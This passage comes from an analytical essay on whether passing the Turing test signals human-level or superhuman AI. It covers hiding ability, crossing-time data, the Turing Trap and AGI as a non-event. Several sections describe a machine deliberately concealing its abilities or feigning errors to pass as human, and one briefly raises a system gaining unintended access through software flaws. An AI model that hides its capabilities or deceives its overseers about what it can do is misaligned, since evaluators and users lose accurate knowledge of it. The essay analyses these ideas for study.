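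Companies that sell language models aim for correct answers rather than humanlike ones, because that is what their customers want. Kabbach calls what they are building "artificial smartness" and gives spelling as an example. In a study he cites of two standardised exams, only 10.7% of essays by native English speakers had no spelling mistakes, so a model that never misspells a word could arouse suspicion that it is a machine. People have also aroused that suspicion by doing unusually well. At the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, judges repeatedly took one woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

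Kabbach infers that a steadily improving model is at first too bad to seem normal, then good enough, and finally too good. The middle stage is temporary if developers keep aiming for excellence, and a large enough improvement from one model to the next could skip it. Passing would then be an unreliable marker, because the most capable machines could fail, and an unnecessary step, because some developers might never have a machine that passed.

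This applies only to a model that shows everything it can do. Kabbach grants that developers could train a model to make normal mistakes, and GPT-4.5 did well with judges when it was prompted to play a particular human character and hide its knowledge. On many subjects, a normal answer also differs little from an excellent one, so a judge who asks a witness about last weekend, for example, can't spot a machine by an unusually correct reply.

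Kabbach's "normal" has to mean more than average, because people differ. A machine that made exactly the average number of spelling mistakes in every message would eventually stand out for its regularity. To be indistinguishable from people, it would have to reproduce the whole range of human behaviour in the right proportions.

### How much a pass conceals

An early example is a sample exchange in Turing's own paper, in which the interrogator asks a witness to add 34957 to 70764. After about 30 seconds, the witness answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. The witness seems to have forgotten to carry a one into the hundreds column, as people often do. Turing doesn't comment on the error or say whether the witness is the machine. If it is, the machine has made itself look much slower and less accurate at arithmetic than it is.

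Some probability theory shows how far this generalises. Suppose a judge reads one transcript, which is equally likely to come from a human or from a machine. For any set of transcripts A, let H(A) be the probability that a human produces one of them and M(A) the probability that the machine does. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest possible gap between the two:

TV = the maximum of M(A) − H(A) over all sets A.

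It is 0 if the machine behaves exactly as people do, with every transcript equally likely from either, and 1 if no transcript could come from both. The judge has to decide which transcripts to call "machine". If she chooses the set A, she is right about the machine with probability M(A) and right about the human with probability 1 − H(A). Her overall accuracy is

½M(A) + ½[1 − H(A)] = ½ + ½[M(A) − H(A)].

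The best choice of A makes the last bracket equal to TV, so the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2. If an ideal judge can do no better than chance, TV must be zero.

Now suppose an examiner marks the same transcripts with some test f, which could measure arithmetic, wit or anything else that appears in them. The machine's expected score minus the human's is the sum of f(x)[M(x) − H(x)] over all transcripts x. The differences M(x) − H(x) add up to zero, because each set of probabilities adds up to one. Subtracting the lowest possible mark from every f(x) therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and each mark now lies between zero and max f − min f. The positive differences add up to TV, and so do the negative ones if we ignore their sign. It follows that

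the gap in expected scores ≤ TV × (max f − min f).

For example, if the best possible judge is right 60% of the time, the total variation distance (TV) between the machine's conversations and people's is 0.2, and their average scores on a test marked out of 100 can differ by at most 20 points. If TV is zero, the averages must be equal on every test. A machine therefore can't be perfectly indistinguishable from people and also outscore them on average in the same conversations.

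The result limits only the performance the machine displays. Its ability may be much greater, as when a chess master deliberately loses to a child. The result also assumes an ideal judge. Real judges miss clues, so their failure to beat chance does not prove that TV is zero. An examiner might still find large differences in the transcripts.

Suppose that people answer a certain kind of hard sum correctly within five seconds 20% of the time, and that the machine does so 99% of the time. If the judge looks only at whether the answer is quick and correct, TV for one question is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. By saying "machine" whenever it is, she will be right 89.5% of the time. Three quick, correct answers in a row give a likelihood ratio of

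(0.99 / 0.20)³ ≈ 121,

which means that they are about 121 times as likely to come from the machine as from a person. Starting from even odds, the judge can be about 99% confident that she is talking to the machine. To prevent this, the machine would have to answer slowly or wrongly four times out of five, so its score would fall from 99% to 20% with no change in its ability.

The figure of 121 assumes that each answer is independent of the others, which is unlikely for people. If one person in five always got such sums right and everyone else never did, the machine would be only about 4.9 times as likely as a person to give three correct answers, and the judge could be only 83% confident. More sums would hardly help her. It would help more to switch to chess or to translation from several languages, because few people are exceptional at all of these. To pass as human, a machine with many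 superhuman abilities would therefore have to hide more than one that is only good at arithmetic.

### Milestones defined by effects

Some forecasters have defined milestones by AI's effect on the world, which avoids the need for a general theory of intelligence. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra described transformative AI as software with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. More precisely, it would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, from 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Cotra compared machines with the human brain to estimate when such software might arrive, but she did not require it to behave like a person.

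In 2021 her colleague Holden Karnofsky wrote about AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", and argued that it could be narrower than AGI and still change the world enormously.

Neither definition requires anyone to mistake the AI for a human. If AI systems discovered new drugs and designed better batteries, these would work whether or not the systems could pass a Turing test. Research also includes persuading funders and managing staff, so a system that automated all of it would have to communicate well, but it could do so without hiding that it was a machine. In his 2012 article, French imagined a computer that says, "I can't pass a Turing Test, but so what?" and offers to discuss romantic poetry or the financial crisis instead. It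 compares itself to a priest who gives useful advice about marriage without ever having been married.

Hayes and Ford would have approved of this computer. They knew an early version of Kurzweil's argument but preferred to build superhuman tools that amplify human thinking, as hydraulics amplify muscle. Such tools don't have to go through a human-like stage first.

Definitions based on effects don't give advance warning. Economists can measure faster growth only after it has begun, and it may begin long after the technology exists if firms are slow to adopt it. Anyone who wants that warning still needs an earlier sign, and these definitions leave open whether passing as human would be a good one.

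### Playing a human on request

Defenders of the Turing test can reply that a machine able to do everything people can do would also be able to play a person when asked. Passing would then be a by-product of superintelligence. Whitby rejected a similar claim, that any truly intelligent machine would be able to pass, because the test measures cultural similarity and we would not use it to decide whether a person is intelligent. His answer works for intelligence in general, since many clever people could not pass as natives of a distant country. It is less convincing for a superintelligence, which might learn a culture far better than any human outsider could.

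Turing's paper contains some theoretical support for the reply. He explained that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete state machine, which moves between distinct states according to fixed rules, so well that an interrogator could not tell the two apart. But the computer needs a table of the other machine's rules, and Turing noted that someone must program it afresh for each new machine. Nobody has such a table for a person, and people may not be discrete state machines.

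A superintelligence would therefore need information about people as well as computing power. It might predict what ring fingers do from an anatomy textbook. It would have more trouble predicting average reaction times to pairs of words if nobody had measured them, though it could measure them itself with access to enough people. A typical judge would not have the data either, so lacking it would matter only against an unusually well-prepared judge.

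The reply also assumes a single system with nearly every human ability. Superhuman AI might instead consist of many specialised systems that cannot hold a conversation but together outdo human scientists and engineers. Even a system that could pass as human might never do so, like the honest machine that Oppy and Dowe imagined.

If passing is only a by-product of superintelligence, it also comes too late to be a milestone on the way there. Language models have already passed under some conditions without being superintelligent, so superintelligence can't explain their success. The reply gives a reason to expect that a superintelligence could pass, but no reason to think superintelligence is near when an earlier machine passes.

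## The view that human level is passed without a stop

Matching human ability might be a sign that superintelligence is near, even if passing the Turing test is not. Some writers expect machines to reach human level and then keep improving at least as fast as before. On this view, human-level AI would exist only briefly before something better replaced it.

Turing himself expected this. In a 1951 lecture, he said that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He pointed out that machines would not die and could improve one another by conversation.

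The statistician Irving John Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

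He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument doesn't depend on the date. However, it starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it doesn't show that the step up from human level will be quick. That step will be quick only if machines about as good as people already speed up AI research.

Before that, Good (1962) suggested another reason to expect little delay. He imagined engineers starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but a small percentage more would then buy "the level of the baby Newton and better". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later compared AI progress to a train that might not even slow down at Humanville Station and would probably "swoosh right by".

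### What a short crossing requires

If crossing the human range takes an amount of progress W, and machines progress at a rate of r a year, they will spend W/r years within it. That time will be short if W is small or r is large, provided nothing slows machines down when they reach human level.

There is no obvious reason why AI progress should stop at human level. Evolution built the human brain under limits that don't apply to a data centre, such as the energy a body can supply and the size of a baby's head at birth. Chess programs overtook the best human players and kept improving. In draughts, a program can't do better than draw against a perfect opponent, but that limit comes from the game and applies to any player.

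Progress would speed up if AI took over part of AI research, so machines could cross the last part of the human range quickly even if the whole range is wide. Suppose they would need 40 years to cross it at a constant rate, or 10 years for each quarter. If AI's own contribution doubles the rate after each quarter, the four quarters take 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, or 18.75 years in all. The last quarter, from very good to best in the world, takes 15 months.

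However, the doubling is an assumption. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and experiments take computer time no matter how clever the experimenter is. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore too strong. Kurzweil's inference doesn't depend on this feedback, because it relies on advantages computers already have.

### Yudkowsky's scale

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that human intelligence spans a narrow range. People usually think of intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein, he wrote, because they deal socially only with other humans. His own line begins with a mouse and a chimp. The village idiot and Einstein come soon after, almost side by side, and the line continues far beyond them.

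Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes what this would mean for forecasts. Someone who sees AI reach the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030 might expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Alexander had found this convincing, but he noticed that it depends on how one measures the distances. He tried the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The chimp score is five times the mouse score, while the human score is only three times the chimp score, so the first gap is larger as a ratio. The second gap is larger by subtraction, at 5 points compared with 2. The human range is narrow or wide only relative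 to some scale, and drawings of a line don't have one.

The useful scale for predicting how long AI will stay at human level is the effort it takes to build machines at each level. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, chose this scale in *The range of human intelligence*. The project looked up how many years machines had taken to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people at particular tasks.

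### Four crossings

| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best records because players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A beginner is rated about 800 and an average player 1500, and the highest rating anyone had reached by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the end of AI's crossing of the human range in 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka at 2902. The paper doesn't use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion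 Garry Kasparov, because one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall.

Both dates are uncertain. The date for beginner level comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find the diagram's sources. Ratings are also a less reliable way to compare people with programs when the two mostly play different opponents. But even if each date were off by several years, the crossing would still have taken decades.

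For Go, the early evidence is mostly informed guesswork, since programs rarely played in human tournaments. Katja Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, concludes that they were better than beginners by 1987. She ends the crossing in 2017. That May, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match, and in October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If odds multiply, as the Elo system assumes, and p is the chance that the May version would beat Ke in any one game, the new version was the favourite against him when

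p/(1 − p) × 89/11 > 1,

which is true whenever p is above 11%. After AlphaGo's win in May, that is a safe assumption.

The dates for draughts are less certain. In 1956 the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television that could easily beat novices. In 1994 the program Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley when he withdrew with cancer after six draws. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats Chinook as close to the best human player by then. It relies mainly on Wikipedia, whose accounts of these events disagree in places, and calls the data somewhat unreliable. Another AI Impacts case study (2020) found that machines took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level at the computer game StarCraft.

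Image recognition is the exception. In the ImageNet contest, a program names up to five things that a photograph might show and is marked right if any of them is correct. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19% for five people, including project members and friends, who tried the task. The program AlexNet did better in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%. The benchmark for high human performance was a single annotator who had practised on a few hundred pictures and got 5.1% wrong. A program from Microsoft researchers reached 4.5% in 2015.

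### Why most of them took decades

The ImageNet range is narrow partly because nobody competes at labeling photographs. Chess champions have spent most of their lives on the game, whereas the best annotator had studied the categories for a research project. If thousands of people had trained for years at labeling, the best of them might have made far fewer mistakes, and machines would have taken longer to catch up.

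The beginners also differ in skill. Someone who has just learned chess plays about as badly as the rules allow. Chess programs seem to have started at this level, so they spent almost no time below the human range and 49 years inside it. But someone who has never seen ImageNet has been recognising objects since infancy, with a visual system that evolved over millions of years. Programs spent more than 14 years below that person's level and only three more reaching the trained annotator's. Image recognition therefore fits Yudkowsky's picture, while chess looks like the reverse.

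How fast a program improves also depends on its method. As one commenter at Slate Star Codex noted, early chess programs looked at sequences of moves to a certain depth, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with depth. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so without shortcuts, looking one move further takes about 30 times as much computing. If computing power doubles every two years, a thirtyfold increase takes almost ten years. Good programs did better than this by skipping most sequences, but exponential growth in hardware still brought only steady gains in playing strength.

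A new method can shorten the last part of the crossing. As of September 2015, no Go program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. AlphaGo used deep neural networks, which learn from examples and games which moves are worth considering. AlexNet was also a deep network, and in the two years before it, every team in the contest had mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The three-year crossing in image recognition began when the decisive technique arrived, while the chess figure includes decades of slow progress with older techniques. If later AI improves with learning methods like these, the three years are a better guide to how fast it will improve, though not to how wide a range it has to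 cross.

### From games to general ability

These cases count against the idea that machines pass quickly through the human range in every task, but they are weaker evidence about general intelligence. AI Impacts notes that most of its examples are board games and that training may matter less for general intelligence than for games. Much of the gap between a chess novice and a grandmaster comes from practice. Yudkowsky was comparing two people's underlying ability to learn and reason, which could differ much less than their chess ratings do.

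His supporters can also appeal to biology. Human brains are nearly alike compared with those of other animals, which suggests that it would take little engineering to get from an ordinary one to an exceptional one. AI Impacts replies that similar design doesn't guarantee similar performance. Runners have nearly the same body plan, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations also appear in every generation, so some people would be cleverer than others even if intelligence were hard to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part will make it better. This reply weakens the argument from biology but doesn't show that the range is wide, and AI Impacts accepts that human variation alone is weak evidence of how fast AI will progress.

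Direct comparisons of performance suggest that human ability varies widely in some kinds of intellectual work. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. The forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* adds that in many cognitive tasks, the median practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. But output depends on skill, resources and persistence as well as intelligence, so these comparisons don't show how far apart Yudkowsky's two people are in intelligence.

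Measuring how long machines take to cross the human range can also be the wrong approach. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to record this time, from the worst human performance to the best. Some machines had been tested only against experts, so their earlier progress could not be dated. On other tasks, people and programs differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made than in how many. The project turned to comparing their advantages and sources of error instead.

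ImageNet shows why that is sensible. In 2015, programs outperformed the trained human annotator on this one set of photographs, but MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* later reported that people still recognised objects better than programs did in real-world applications.

### Abilities that cross at different times

If one skill can be superhuman in some conditions and subhuman in others, the same is likely true of a whole mind. Alexander suggested in 2017 that a machine that seems to stay at human level for years may be far above people in some respects and far below in others. A self-driving car of that time had faster reflexes than any driver and never got lost, but it coped worse with ice or an animal running into the road. On average, the car drove about as well as a person, but not in much the same way. Alexander still found it surprising that such averages fell within the human range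 so often.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there may be no fact about when such a system reaches human level. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and nobody has a principled way to weigh all the possible goals and environments. Suppose that, on some agreed measure, a system is 10 times as good as people at mathematics and 0.6 times as good at learning unfamiliar games. With equal weights, its average is 5.3, far above human level. If the games count for 95%, the average is 1.07, close to human level, and if only the games count, it is 0.6, below human level.

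Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "strict AGI" for AI that behaves indistinguishably from a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. In her view, engineers would have to fix the weaknesses of today's chatbots and also make them worse at some things to meet that standard. She warns that superintelligence could catch us off guard if we wait for AI to act just like us first. Even on a single scale of intelligence, a machine could reach an overall human level with a different mixture of strengths, as climbers can reach the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

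The chatbots that Schneider discusses, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2, far exceeded people at some things but struggled with others that adults find basic, such as counting. Similarly, Alexander writes that people could still exploit chess programs' weaknesses long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and that a person and a computer working together could play better than either alone.

Image classifiers are uneven within a single ability. They recognise objects under a huge range of conditions, but researchers can make them mislabel a picture by altering it in ways the human eye can't detect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered pictures that people don't see. The mistakes look absurd to a person, but they come from a different way of recognising things rather than a failure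 to recognise anything.

The date one ability reaches human level can also depend on what counts as part of the system. Suppose a model working alone loses track of long tasks but completes them with software that keeps its notes in order. It has reached human level at those tasks only if the software counts as part of the system.

### The last ability to catch up

Suppose that ability i reaches human level in year tᵢ, and that the last ability does so in year T. By then, ability i has been at or above human level for T − tᵢ years. Chess gives an idea of how large a lead can become. By July 2020, fourteen years after Rybka passed the best human rating, the top program stood at 3558, or 676 points above Carlsen's best. If the ratings are comparable, a player of Carlsen's peak strength could expect to score about

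1/(1 + 10^(676/400)) ≈ 0.02

points per game against it, or one point in fifty games. A system that had finally caught up with people at everything would have leads like this wherever it had passed them early and kept improving.

If AGI means matching people at every cognitive task, and machines pass people at different tasks at very different times, the first AGI would be far beyond people at most tasks. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could even arrive first, because it has to exceed people only in "virtually all domains", so people could still be ahead in a few. AGI would then be a poor warning of superintelligence. This is also a reason to think machines won't stop at human level, even if the human range is wide. They could take decades to cross that range in each field and still never have a period when they equal people overall, provided they cross it at sufficiently different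 times in different fields.

Progress can end in some fields, as it did in draughts, where researchers worked out in 2007 how either side can force a draw. The abilities also have to be available to one system. For example, a chess engine's lead over people does not help a language model that cannot use it.

The most serious objection is that an uneven system may be only as useful as its weakest ability allows. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project a thousand times as fast as people, who do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The project then takes

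0.1 + 0.9/1000 = 0.1009

of the original time, so it goes only about ten times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However superhuman the AI becomes at its share, the speed-up can't exceed ten while people do the rest. An intelligence explosion could be slow to start for the same reason, if AI could write programs superbly but could not choose which experiments were worth running.

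The objection holds until machines have caught up with people, but it gives no reason to expect a stop at human level. If the AI learned to do the remaining 10% at the same speed as the rest, the project would go a thousand times as fast instead of ten. The weaker the last ability had been, the more suddenly the AI could use the strengths it had held back. Only work that no amount of intelligence can hurry, such as waiting to see whether a patient recovers, would set a lasting limit, and that would slow a superintelligence as much as a machine at human level.

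## The view that humans should not be the measure of AI progress

The terms "human-level AI" and "superhuman AI" suggest a single scale of progress, on which superhuman AI is the next step after human level. Some economists, philosophers and computer scientists want to abandon this scale. They argue that it leads companies to build the wrong machines and that it misdescribes what machines can do. The objection about companies could be right even if the scale were accurate.

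### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes augmenting workers, so that they can do things that were impossible before, from automating their work, so that a machine does the same things in their place. An employer will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation has mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries, and notes that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820.

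A machine that replicates human abilities is well suited to automating human work, and once employers can buy one, workers gain little by threatening to leave. Brynjolfsson traces workers' bargaining power to their knowledge. Most of the useful knowledge in a business used to be in workers' heads, where employers could not own it, and no one person could know enough to run even a medium-sized firm. Firms therefore had to pay many people and give them some say. The owner of software, by contrast, can copy the knowledge in it, sell it or keep it from everyone else.

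A government could still tax the owners and share out the money. But people who lived on these payments could do little to protect them, because nobody would need their work. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, a stable situation in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

He thinks several groups have reasons to walk into it. Researchers like to copy human skills because a skill people already have must be possible and is probably useful. Managers can put a machine into one step of an existing process and measure the savings without reorganising anything else. American tax law also favours automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm with no employees pays no payroll tax.

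Brynjolfsson's other main claim is that automating existing work misses most of the possible gains, because people and machines together can do far more than people already do alone. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine. Similarly, robot cashiers might have saved bookshops a little money, while Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

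The Greek example is a good argument against automating a fixed list of jobs, but not against AGI. Some Greeks were inventors, so machines that matched people at everything could have gone on to develop the medicine.

The larger range of joint work also helps workers less than it seems to. Brynjolfsson is surely right that people and machines can do many more tasks together than people can do alone, since nobody can etch a computer chip by hand. But workers' bargaining power depends on the joint tasks that machines can't do alone. Suppose people and machines can do 100 tasks together, and machines can do 20 of them alone, so 80 still need a person. If the joint total grows to 300 and machines can do 290 of those alone, only 10 still need a person.

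Brynjolfsson's evidence that whole jobs are hard to automate is also becoming dated. He cites a 2018 study he did with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, before today's language models existed, that examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task.

By "human-like" AI, Brynjolfsson mainly means machines that can do what people do, whether or not anyone mistakes them for people. A self-service till replaces a cashier without resembling one, and a superhuman machine could replace workers just as thoroughly. Workers lose power when a machine can take their place, so making AI less like a person would not be enough to avoid the trap. Brynjolfsson partly allows for this when he says that most technologies both replace and augment people, depending on how firms use them. He would rather change taxes and training than have officials pick technologies.

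### What to test instead

*The next Turing tests*, a Policy Forum article published in *Science* in August 2026, extends the complaint from economics to how researchers test AI. In it, Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues argue that the Turing test still shapes how people think about AI, even though researchers largely stopped using it as a formal benchmark years ago. They see the test's focus on human-like intelligence in current discussions of AGI and superintelligence, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre to which one of them belongs.

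Company definitions of AGI support at least part of this diagnosis. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the definitions used by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and finds that all three measure AI against humans without specifying which humans. It concludes that human level is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". But a definition such as OpenAI's requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, not to resemble them. The influence of Turing's game is clearer in the "Economic Turing Test" favoured by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees the same influence on investors. He told Communications of the ACM, for the article *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, that society is betting heavily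 on AGI being close partly because language models arguably pass the test.

Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues propose looking at AI from three standpoints (diversity, partnership and systemicity) instead of asking whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. Diversity means asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. A hospital that wants a program to transcribe consultations, for example, needs one that gets drug names right and marks the words it could not hear, regardless of how it compares with the average doctor at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

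Partnership concerns what happens to people who work with AI. A tutoring program might raise pupils' marks while they use it but leave them worse at solving problems alone. A school could check for this with an end-of-year exam that pupils take without the program.

Systemicity covers effects on society that no single user would notice. A program that writes job applications helps the first few applicants who use it. If everybody uses it, the applications no longer help employers choose, and applicants who write well lose an advantage. Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA* reports that the researchers want to simulate such effects in test environments before a system goes into use. They would also rather measure a system's overall benefits and harms than check how well it aligns with human values.

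These proposals stop using humans as the standard of ability but still hold that AI should benefit them. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) takes a similar position. It calls for many specific goals in place of AGI and suggests that, if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

Comparisons with people would still be useful for some purposes, such as deciding how much human checking a program needs. Whether a doctor can safely rely on a program depends partly on whether she could spot its mistakes, which depends on how its ability compares with hers.

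### AGI as an event

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2025) object on more factual grounds, arguing that AI will not have sudden effects on reaching any particular level of capability. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to change little on the day it arrives. They contrast this with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its effects on the war and world politics were immediate.

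AGI is hard to recognise because every kind of definition has a problem. If AGI means outperforming people at most valuable work, whether an AI qualifies depends on its circumstances as well as its abilities. However capable it is, an AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society won't let it run large experiments on patients. If AGI means understanding and reasoning as people do, observers have to infer this from behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan think the Turing test failed to show this, because engineers can build machines that pass without the inner workings the test was supposed to detect. If AGI means high scores on a set of tests, developers will train for the tests.

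They use OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that could search the web and run programs, to illustrate the problem. A more competent version would be superhuman at chess simply because it could download a chess engine. It might meet some definitions of AGI while failing badly at many real jobs.

The disagreement since then fits their account. Chen and colleagues declared in *Nature* that AGI had arrived, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and the physicist who coined the term said so too. Others deny it, whereas nobody argues like this about whether an atomic bomb has gone off.

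Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to affect the economy slowly because businesses have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise work before a technology can raise output. This took decades with electricity and computers. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. People also move to other work as machines take over their tasks, so what counts as "most valuable work" keeps changing.

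In discussing danger, they distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it receives, while power is its ability to change the world, which depends on the access people give it. They argue that people can keep even a very capable system as a tool. The distinction is useful, but capability and power are not fully independent. A system that is good at finding software flaws, for instance, may be able to get access that nobody meant to give it.

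*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself foresees chief executives being able to hand most big decisions to AI systems, and that such systems would be AGI or very close to it. That is probably true, but Kapoor and Narayanan can accept it because they doubt that AGI's arrival would be a distinct event and already grant that future systems may satisfy some definitions of AGI.

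### A threshold that could matter

The arguments about what AI developers should aim for don't settle whether machines will surpass people, which could happen even if it was the wrong goal. Brynjolfsson may be right that companies ought to build AI that augments workers, but his own account of their incentives suggests that many will do something else.

Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is least secure for AI research itself. Technology usually spreads slowly because its inventors have to wait for other people to adopt it, but a company that uses its own models to build better ones doesn't have to wait for customers. They reply that progress would still be limited by the cost of computing, the need for real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. They admit they could be wrong, and they want early warning systems for AI self-improvement.

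A smooth increase in AI's contribution to research could produce a sudden change. Suppose an improvement of size 1 lets AI find a further improvement of size k, which leads to another of size k², and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. The same sum describes a nuclear chain reaction in which each splitting atom causes an average of k more to split. In this one respect, the bomb may be a better analogy for AI than Kapoor and Narayanan allow.

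The calculation doesn't show that k will ever reach 1, and it doesn't connect that point with human level. A system that is extremely good at designing and testing models could push k above 1 even if it was very bad at small talk, while one that passes as human could contribute almost nothing to research. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly say that AGI could arrive long before self-improvement or long after it. People who expect an intelligence explosion have good reason to look for a threshold, but they should look for it in how well systems do AI research.

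### Many abilities and no single order

Brynjolfsson avoids the phrase "human-level" because he thinks it wrongly implies that intelligence has a single dimension. A pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than any person, and chimpanzees beat people at some short-term memory tasks. He adds that engineers often find it easier to make a machine superhuman at something new, such as searching billions of web pages, than to match people at everyday tasks, such as picking the ripest blueberry.

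Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, divides ability into 14 kinds that may come apart in an AI system. One system is better than another overall, whatever weight anyone gives to each ability, only if it is at least as good at all of them and better at some. Suppose the 14 abilities were independent and ties never happened. For two systems of the same general standard, the chance that one of them would lead on every ability is

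2 × (1/2)¹⁴ = 1/8192.

Clear rankings are more common than they would be if abilities were independent. A company's new model, for example, may well beat its old one at nearly everything. But people and language models have such different strengths that in most comparisons each will be better at some things. Which one is better overall then depends on how much weight each ability gets, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue.

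This is a more serious problem for "human-level" than for "superhuman". A machine that was better than people at all 14 abilities would have a higher average under any weighting. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to this, and only someone who gave great weight to the few exceptions could dispute that a machine meeting it was superhuman. Whether a machine is human-level depends on the weighting unless it equals people at everything. Someone can therefore reject the idea of a single scale and still expect machines to become superhuman.

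## What a pass in a Turing test has shown so far

For most of the Turing test's history, people could only argue about what a pass would show, because no program came close against attentive judges. The 2014 announcement that Eugene Goostman had passed did not really change this. It counted fooling 33% of the judges as a pass, based on Turing's forecast for the year 2000. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) points out that this forecast was a prediction, not a pass mark. The 30% pass mark that the forecast implies would also be very low. In recent experiments, ELIZA, Weizenbaum's scripted program from the 1960s, beat real people in 23% of its games.

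The experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) are the best evidence so far that a machine can pass.

### The experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began with two-party tests. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, judges identified GPT-4 with its best prompt as human 49.7% of the time, and actual people as human only 66% of the time. In a later two-party study, the rates were 54% for GPT-4 and 77% for the newer GPT-4o. These scores are hard to interpret because a judge can call every witness human, and 50% is not obviously the right standard when real people score 66%. In a three-party test, by contrast, a machine that behaves just as people do will win half its games.

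For the three-party experiments, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The judge chatted with two witnesses, a person and a machine, in side-by-side windows and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Participants judged four games and played the human witness in four others. There were 1,023 games. A typical conversation ran to eight messages, so most judges saw only about four replies from each witness.

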